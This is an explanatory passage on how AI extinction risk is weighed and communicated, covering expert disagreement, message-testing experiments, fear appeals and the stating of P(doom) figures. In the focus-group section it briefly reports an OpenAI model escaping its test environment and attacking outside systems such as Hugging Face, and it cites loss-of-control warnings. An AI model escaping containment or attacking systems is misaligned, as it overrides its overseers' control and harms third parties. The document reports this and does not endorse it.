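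*Unfair distribution* gives people a reason to object even when the total harm is small. Extinction would kill everyone, so the unfairness would be mainly in who gets the benefits. Shareholders might collect most of the profit from building AI quickly, while people who had never used it faced the same danger.

Fairness can also conflict with avoiding large disasters, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose two workers must split a risk that totals one expected death. If one worker takes all of it, exactly one person dies. If each takes an independent 50% chance of dying, they share the risk equally, but there is a 25% chance that both die. A person who cares about both fairness and avoiding large disasters has to decide which matters more.

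*Irreversibility* is a strong reason for caution. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but after extinction nobody could rebuild or learn from the mistake. This justifies giving up some benefits to keep options open while researchers gather evidence. However, delay can also do irreversible harm, because if AI would speed up the discovery of cures, some patients will die waiting for them.

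*Scientific ignorance* concerns probability. When scientists know little about a hazard, the range of possible probabilities is wider, and the high end can dominate the average. If they think the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their average estimate is about 5%. Ignorance isn't evidence that a hazard is dangerous, since a substance nobody has studied may be harmless. A layperson's unfamiliarity with a hazard doesn't widen the range, because scientists may understand the hazard well.

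*Dread* is the hardest quality to defend as a separate reason to care more about a risk. Sunstein suspects that "dread" may be mostly another word for perceived risk. It may also include a guess about probability, since people don't dread things they believe are impossible. He suggests a narrower meaning, a death preceded by unusual pain and suffering, and cites evidence that people would pay more to prevent deaths from cancer than from heart disease. Such suffering is a sensible reason to care more about an outcome, but it wouldn't apply to a sudden and painless extinction.

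Fear is also unpleasant, so a government can count it as a harm. It should then consider every way to reduce that harm, including correcting a false belief that causes the fear. It helps to ask people what exactly they dread. They may name something of value that the experts left out, or describe an event that can't happen.

### A thousand deaths a year or a tiny chance of extinction

Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1 in 8 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise kills nobody.

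| | Steady hazard | Extinction hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1.25/10,000,000 × 8 billion = 1,000 |
| An average person's chance of dying from it in a year | 1.25 in 10 million | 1.25 in 10 million |
| Chance that it kills nobody in a century | None | About 99.999% |
| People left if it kills | Almost everyone | Nobody |

The best reason for treating the extinction hazard as worse is that it could also prevent everyone who would have lived later from existing. Let $N$ be the number of future people and $w$ the weight one gives to each, compared with a person alive today. The expected loss per year, measured in present lives, is

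$$\frac{1.25}{10{,}000{,}000} \times (8\text{ billion} + wN)$$

If $N$ is 800 billion and future people count equally, the loss is 101,000 lives a year. If each counts only one-hundredth as much, the loss is 2,000, still twice that from the steady hazard. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing will set $w$ to zero and get 1,000 again. Even that person may care about things they hope will outlast them, such as a language, a science or a family, and these would disappear too.

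A second reason is doubt about the probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts' model is badly wrong and that the true annual chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths then rise from 1,000 to about 1,800 a year. This is a good reason to worry more, but because the two hazards no longer have equal expected deaths, it doesn't show that extinction deserves extra weight beyond its expected deaths.

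The cost of prevention can also justify different policies. If a million dollars would save more expected lives from the steady hazard, even someone who thinks extinction is worse has a reason to spend the money there first.

Other common reactions are errors. Extinction has never happened, but that is almost no evidence about a chance this small. A vivid film about one hazard doesn't make that hazard more likely. A government also can't ignore the extinction hazard because each person's chance of dying from it is tiny, because the same reasoning would require it to ignore the steady hazard, which kills 1,000 people every year.

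Forecasts for AI are much higher than the figure in this example. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is nearly 400 times higher. It implies about 390,000 expected deaths a year, not counting future people. Anyone who accepts that forecast has a reason to take the danger seriously, whatever they think of future generations. Much of the argument about AI is therefore about whether to believe such forecasts.

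### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably believe one expert over another without becoming an expert too. Settling the question oneself is unpromising, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out, because experts have a large advantage from their training. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use instead:

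- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with them
- other experts' appraisals of them, including credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman defines an expert in the strong sense as someone who knows many truths about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert knows only the evidence and what others think of it. Catastrophic AI risk may have experts only in the weaker sense. A machine-learning researcher knows a lot about training models, and a historian may know a lot about arms races, but nobody's beliefs about how a superintelligent system would behave have been tested.

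Laypeople usually can't check a technical premise, such as whether training gives a model lasting goals, but they can notice whether each side answers the other's objections. Goldman thinks that if one expert keeps rebutting an opponent's evidence and the opponent never manages a reply, the first expert probably knows more. Quick, fluent answers are weaker evidence, because they may come from practice at debating.

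The academic literature on existential risk from AI does poorly on this test. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they reviewed discussed the money, chips, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. One exception, a paper by Thorstad, argues that physical and economic limits could stop the rapid growth in AI's abilities that many predictions assume. Researchers who expect a catastrophe should answer that objection. Some may have done so in blogs and books, where much of this debate takes place but which Bareis and colleagues excluded. Sceptics who say that people can always switch off a dangerous system should also explain what happens if it conceals the danger until it is too late.

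Counting the experts on each side seems easier. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, collected signatures for a statement comparing extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis and colleagues say eminent supporters have given such warnings considerable legitimacy.

Goldman shows why numbers can mislead. Let $X$ mean that one expert believes a claim $H$, and $Y$ that another does. Learning that both believe it should multiply the odds that $H$ is true by

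$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not }H)}$$

If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether $H$ is true or false, the second fraction is 1 and the extra opinion adds no evidence. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of believing $H$ if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, and you start out 50% sure. If ten experts judge independently and all believe $H$, you should be 98% sure. If nine of them copied the first, you should be 60% sure.

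Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that people's opinions can sometimes add evidence even when they depend on the opinions of others. For example, a student who carefully compares several teachers before following one gives us some reason to trust that teacher. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because such a student is more likely to agree with a teacher who is right.

AI researchers form their views only partly independently. They criticise one another's work, but they also read many of the same papers and are concentrated in a few places. Sunstein notes that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk together, and sees no reason to think experts are immune. This could affect safety researchers who share an office as well as sceptics who share an employer.

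A list of signatories also doesn't show how many experts read the statement and refused to sign. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who puts it at 50%. The list does show that the worry has serious support within the field, which is useful to anyone who thought it came only from science fiction.

*Credentials* don't settle the disagreement either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the danger. In Goldman's account, a credential shows that established experts think someone has mastered the field's basic methods and facts. The award is good evidence that all three understand neural networks, but there is no established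 method of forecasting an AI catastrophe for them to have mastered.

*Interests* are often easier for laypeople to check. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because the companies may have chosen to study better drugs. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. Goldman warns that researchers may habitually exaggerate their findings to outsiders to attract funding. This could apply both to people who promise great things from AI and to people who warn about it.

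*Living with Ignorance* discusses what to do when all the experts may have biases or interests of their own. The public can still look for warnings from people who gave something up to speak, such as their job, and for agreement between people with opposing interests.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A forecast of extinction is much harder to check. If it comes true, nobody will be left to check it. If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance could still have made a reasonable estimate. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, but those checked so far have not shown either the superforecasters or the experts to be more accurate.

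Laypeople may not have to choose between experts for every decision. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1%, another puts it at 20%, and both think a safety measure would reduce that chance by a tenth. The measure would prevent 8 million expected deaths by the lower estimate and 160 million by the higher one. Anyone who thinks preventing 8 million expected deaths justifies the measure can support it without deciding which expert is right. The choice matters more for a measure that seems justified at 20% but not at 1%, such as a long halt to AI development, and for anyone who thinks LeCun's estimate of almost zero is credible.

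## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Polls measure what people think about AI, but they can't show how a particular message affects them. To test a message, researchers randomly assign people to read a warning or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the warning. Researchers have run a few such experiments on AI, along with looser tests that have no comparison group, and have measured success in different ways.

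| Measure | Typical question | What may stay the same after a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | How much the person worries about it |
| Concern | How worried are you about it? | Whether the person wants a new law |
| Ranking of messages | Which of these messages is the most compelling? | All of the person's opinions about AI |
| Policy support | Should companies have to test AI systems before release? | Whether the person would vote on the issue |
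| Action | Did the person sign, donate or write to a politician? | What the government does |

A message can do well on one measure and badly on another. The Argument's poll suggests that if a message convinced 100 more voters that extinction from AI was likely, and they then set priorities like those who already thought so, only about two more of them would name AI as a top issue. Conversely, someone who reads about fraud may come to support safety tests but still think extinction is impossible.

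### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

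One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

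The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

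Researchers who test many hypotheses will find some differences by chance, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. After they corrected for this, only the two increases in the first row and the increase of 0.18 were clearly statistically significant. The headlines therefore made AI seem a little more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a step, and did not consistently make present harms seem less serious.

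Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Whether or not they saw the extinction headlines, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones. They expected the two to have about the same impact, which is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity. Scope insensitivity may explain this, or people may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad.

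The experiments also tested only part of the critics' charge, because they measured readers' concern and not what newsrooms or legislatures do. News space and legislative time are limited, so extinction warnings could crowd out present harms there even if no reader became less concerned about them. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

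### An hour of argument at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 gave people about an hour of argument, compared with the minute or two it takes to read five headlines. The median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

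The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the effect look larger than it was, because attendees chose one of seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

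| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, probably because the others had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. If so, a second talk to the same audience would have less effect than the first. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

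The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already 50% before it began. AI researchers gave AI Impacts an estimate of 5% in 2023 in answer to nearly the same question. Respondents to the Harvard survey were also told to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference, which may have raised their estimates. About 180 people attended, and half completed both surveys.

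Soares co-wrote the book and is also an author of the study, along with Kestin. They had an interest in the result, so an independent team would have been more convincing, though this doesn't mean the figures are wrong. The study also had no comparison group, but that matters less than usual because little else is likely to have changed people's minds within an hour. Although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody asked them again a month later.

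### Asking people to choose between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. For each question, they chose the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

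A simple way to score a message in such a test is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as best} - \text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Of the six topics, jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most groups of the public, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice like this reveals small preferences that ratings would miss if people called every message "very important". But people pick one message over another in every question, so some message must rank last however good they all are. Suppose that out of every 100 people, a message about jobs would get 30 to write to a politician, one about children 29 and one about extinction 28. Extinction would rank last, although it worked almost as well as the others. The ranking would be the same if the figures were 3, 2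 and 0.

The test also asked people to predict their own behaviour, without requiring them to sign anything, and it had no comparison group that was shown no message. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most action. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely thought of it as political, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

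Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, and a better-written message about extinction might have raised the average for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and older people, and an AI-assisted weapon that kills millions would also be a catastrophe. The test is therefore stronger evidence against those three extinction messages than against talking about catastrophe at all.

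Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by *terror management theory*, which says that people defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding or rejecting them. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strong version of the claim, because people who read extinction headlines moved towards the warning on average.

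A simpler explanation is that many people find the danger implausible or remote. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction said other problems were more important, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. Some objected to the comparison with nuclear war. People may not know their real motives, but if these are the real reasons, campaigners would do better to explain why preparations have to start early than to avoid mentioning death.

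The ranking is also more than a year old. Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test before the Hugging Face incident became widely known and before AI researchers' warnings in September 2026, and either could have changed how plausible extinction sounds. Even an up-to-date ranking would not settle whether it is acceptable to choose messages by how well they mobilise people.

### From worry to support for rules

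In May 2024, another team measured support for regulation directly. They assigned about 3,000 Americans to read either a definition of AI alone or the definition followed by a mock news article of around 400 words. One article described how AI would improve medical care, make streets safer and provide personal tutoring, while the other described medical errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

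The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 and had no clear effect on support for regulation. People evidently don't decide how much regulation they want based only on how good or bad they expect AI to be. The negative article also made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, a side effect communicators might regret.

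These effects may be somewhat inaccurate, because the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The two groups of readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, although everyone had to pass an attention check. The negative article was also about everyday harms, not catastrophic ones. In an earlier experiment, some people read a single sentence saying that AI brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". About 55% of them supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence, though one sentence probably can't change opinions much.

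A longer explanation may change people's views more. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. So at least a few people became more supportive of regulation without becoming even moderately more concerned.

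Focus groups from the summer of 2026 had similar results. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. Participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific rules.

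In the first round, in July, the script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced this argument with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to participants.

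This suggests that an example can persuade people who distrust the industry's leaders, which fits what is known about availability and trust. But Engagious also made other changes to the script between the rounds, dropping the claim that AI makes people stupider, adding one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from mentioning the incident. Focus groups are also small, and people in them hear one another's reactions. The result is a good reason to run an experiment in which a random half of the participants hear about the incident.

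### When fear works

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for much longer in health campaigns, where they call them *fear appeals*. One example is an anti-smoking poster that shows a diseased lung. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach reported in 1953 that frightened people may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget the message and play down the danger.

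The communication researcher Kim Witte later proposed the extended parallel process model to predict which response people will have. In this model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider their *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes the two possible results as danger control and fear control.

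| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Small threat | Ignores the message | Mostly ignores the message |
| Large threat | Controls the fear, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject | Controls the danger, by doing what the message recommends |

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average effect of $d = 0.29$. The letter $d$ stands for the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

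$$d = \frac{M_{\text{fear}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{SD}$$

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means a random person who received the fear appeal would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. With no effect, this would be 50%. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, as Witte's model predicts. They also worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended a lasting habit.

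Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general conditions under which fear appeals backfire, but individual messages sometimes do. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Researchers still disagree about how useful fear appeals are. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that Kok and colleagues think they work only in very rare cases, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours using them.

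Health researchers, too, have measured opinions far more often than actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

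### A danger no single person can reduce

Someone who gets a tetanus vaccination is safer that week, whatever anyone else does. Someone who signs a petition about AI is almost exactly as likely to die in an AI catastrophe as before. Suppose, for illustration, that one letter to a politician raises the chance of a safety law by 1 in 10 million, and that the law would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The letter then reduces the writer's own chance of dying by

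$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

In an invented example, writing a letter lowers everyone's risk of dying by one in a billion. Nobody would write it for their own safety, but in a world of 8 billion people it would prevent eight expected deaths. That makes it a very good use of ten minutes for anyone who cares about strangers. A message that appeals only to self-preservation, as most health messages do, would leave out the best reason to write, which is to protect other people.

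Efficacy also depends on more beliefs when the danger is collective. The letter-writer has to believe that enough other people will write, that the government will respond, and that the law will work, and doubt about any of these can discourage them. In Engagious' focus groups, some liberals doubted that the government would enforce its rules competently. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A message about extinction that describes a specific rule and how inspectors would enforce it addresses at least some of these doubts, while one that tells people to "demand action" addresses none of them.

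The threat half of Witte's model also applies differently to AI risk. Smokers may underestimate how bad lung cancer is, but almost everyone already knows that extinction would be severe. Many people doubt that it will happen, or that it will happen soon. More frightening descriptions of extinction therefore probably add little, and evidence about its likelihood should add more. This would also explain why an actual incident seemed to impress the focus groups more than famous names did.

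Applying the model to AI also risks misreading people. A smoker who denies that smoking causes cancer is wrong, so researchers can reasonably suspect that fear is distorting the smoker's judgment. Someone who says AI will not cause extinction may be controlling their fear, or may have considered the arguments and rejected them, as Yann LeCun has. A campaigner who assumes every sceptic is frightened may not learn which arguments are weak.

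Some evidence suggests that frightening messages about a collective danger can mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as having influenced opinion and policy. They argue that it worked because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one film which of its features mattered. Viewers could also picture a solution, because governments were already negotiating over nuclear weapons when the film came out.

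Campaigners who want to give people a sense of efficacy about AI have less to offer than health campaigners, who can honestly promise that a vaccine offers protection because trials show how well it works. Outside tests of AI systems can catch some dangerous behaviour before release, and incident reports can help companies avoid one another's mistakes, but nobody has shown that any rule would keep a superintelligent system under control. Campaigners who promised such control might collect more signatures, but they would be misleading the people who signed.

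## Stating the probability of a catastrophe

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He had no past cases to check this figure against, whereas weather forecasters and engineers estimating a machine's failure rate can have thousands. A listener will struggle to use his figure without knowing what he based it on.

### What "more than 10%" can mean

A stated probability of catastrophe may be a *personal degree of belief*, meaning how strongly one person expects something. Hubinger's wording, which VandeHei and Allen quote, suggests this reading: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Two people can study the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic error. "More than 10%" also sets only a minimum, so it could describe a belief of 11% or 60%.

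A P(doom) figure can also be the output of a model. Someone splits the path to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that its goals then conflict with ours, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

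Raising the probability of each step by ten percentage points gives an overall probability of 18%, and lowering each by ten gives about 5%. Writing out the steps helps people find where they disagree, but the probability given to each step is still a judgment.

Or the speaker may be expressing deep uncertainty. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about an unprecedented technology. The speaker roughly means that the danger is too plausible to ignore, and might have said 5% or 20% on another day. Good new evidence should change that person's estimate a lot, and usually more than it would change a 10% estimate based on years of relevant study.

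These meanings can become less clear when someone repeats an estimate. In a broadcast transcript from Twin Cities PBS, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar gave Hubinger's view as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which made one researcher's belief sound like a company's position.

### What a listener needs to know

To interpret an estimate, a listener needs to know what outcome it covers, over what period, what conditions the speaker assumes, what the estimate is based on and how much other experts disagree. Speakers rarely give all of this information. Axios, for example, lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction beside Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei may be more pessimistic than Hinton, or he may be including disasters that most people would survive.

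Conditions are especially easy to miss. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told a United Nations meeting that if AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, some AIs will almost certainly be able to get through our defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected a permanent loss of control if people built superintelligence "without more robust alignment". The table compares these two statements with Hubinger's.

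| | Hubinger | Bengio | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All humans die | AIs can get through our defences | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die |
| Probability | More than 10% | "Almost certain" | "I expect" |
| Period | Ten years | Not given | Not given |
| Condition | Not given | AI keeps improving and alignment stays unsolved | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |
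| Basis | Personal judgment | Not given | Personal judgment |
| Spread among experts | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Bengio's "almost certain" sounds far more alarming than Hubinger's 10%, but the two could agree completely. If $D$ is a disaster and $C$ is the condition, then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid C)\,P(C) + P(D \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

Suppose Anna and Ben both think that disaster is 90% likely if alignment stays unsolved and impossible otherwise. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that it stays unsolved, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Anna's overall estimate of disaster is therefore 72%, and Ben's is 9%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely researchers are to solve alignment in time.

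Hubinger's 10% estimate also came with context. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that might improve themselves. Someone who heard only the number might reasonably have been afraid of the chatbots they already used.

### Turning ten years into one

To find what 10% over ten years means for a single year, one can assume that the yearly chance $p$ is constant. Humanity then survives the decade with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, so

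$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 1.05\%$$

This is slightly more than 10% divided by ten, because each year's danger applies only if humanity has survived the years before.

Assuming a constant chance makes more sense for hazards such as earthquakes than for AI. If existing models pose little danger and later ones pose much more, most of the 10% risk falls near the end of the decade. The chance could also fall over time, for instance if researchers find a reliable way to align AI. And people may not know whether AI is dangerous, in which case each year without a disaster is slight evidence that it isn't. The table shows three patterns that all give 10% over ten years.

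| Pattern | Chance in year 1 | Chance in year 10, if humanity is still alive | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 1.05% | 65% |
| 0.1% a year for five years, then about 2% a year | 0.1% | 2.0% | 85% |
| 80% chance of no danger at all, 20% chance of a danger of 6.7% a year | 1.3% | 0.8% | 20% |

A journalist who converted Hubinger's figure into a risk per year or per century would be adding an assumption about how the danger develops over time. Repeating the period the speaker gave is safer.

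### Words, numbers and ranges

A speaker who calls extinction "a serious possibility" instead of giving a number leaves listeners to guess the probability. American intelligence analysts used that phrase in 1951 about a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, asked colleagues who had all approved the sentence what probability they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

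Baruch Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from 2005, when experts feared a bird flu pandemic. Most public health experts saw around a 10% chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Technology experts gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they had probably noticed how concerned the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But even a 10% chance was good reason for concern, because the health experts expected the virus to kill about 15% of those it infected. Listeners could make the same mistake about AI, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may sound just as worried as one who puts it at 50%.

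*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested whether an official vocabulary solves the problem. The 1,202 American and Canadian participants saw NATO's scale for intelligence reports, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%, though some saw it without the numbers. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of civilians would survive, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The table gives results for different wordings of the forecast. The first row covers only people who had seen the scale with its numbers.

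| | Words only | Words and numbers | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate fell in the right range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Answered exactly 50% | 23% | 6% | 3% |

With words alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, so the typical reader learned almost nothing. Some readers may have answered 50% because of the word "half", the only quantity in the forecast itself when it was worded without numbers. Numbers still clearly helped, and adding words to them made no difference. On NATO's scale, a 15% chance that AI kills everyone would be "unlikely", which many people would find reassuring.

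Speakers often worry that admitting uncertainty will make audiences trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, participants read an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

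| | Figure alone | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either kind of trust, while the caveat reduced both. Across four experiments combined, ranges lowered trust in the number slightly ($d = -0.15$), but verbal caveats lowered it much more ($d = -0.55$). A small fall isn't a problem, since people should rely less on an uncertain number. The results were similar for migration, a subject that divides the British public, and people's views on migration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. In a test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate didn't affect trust in the figure or the statisticians.

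The verbal caveat may have done badly because it was vague about how much to doubt the figure, rather than because it used words. A caveat can also be too mild for readers to notice. In these experiments, calling a figure "estimated" did not make readers see it as more uncertain. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, advises writers to give explicit ranges instead.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from experiments by van der Bles and colleagues that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That seems right for official statistics, but it is a guess for extinction, because the experiments tested facts about the past and present, which better data could in principle settle. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people tend to dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. The numbers in the experiments also came from a government statistician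 or an unnamed official report, not from an employee of a company that many people suspect of marketing.

In the third experiment, giving a range of 17,000 to 215,000 around a fall in unemployment of 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range without the central figure did. Experts who give a very wide range for the probability of an AI catastrophe should probably also state their best guess, if they have one.

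### When 50% means "I don't know"

Researchers who ask people for a percentage often get suspiciously many answers of 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found this "blip" at 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. It disappeared when they replaced the open question with a scale of explicit options. Some people had apparently written 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they had no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied what makes the blip larger. According to Mandel and Irwin's summary, it was larger among young and less numerate people, and larger for single events than for frequencies in a population.

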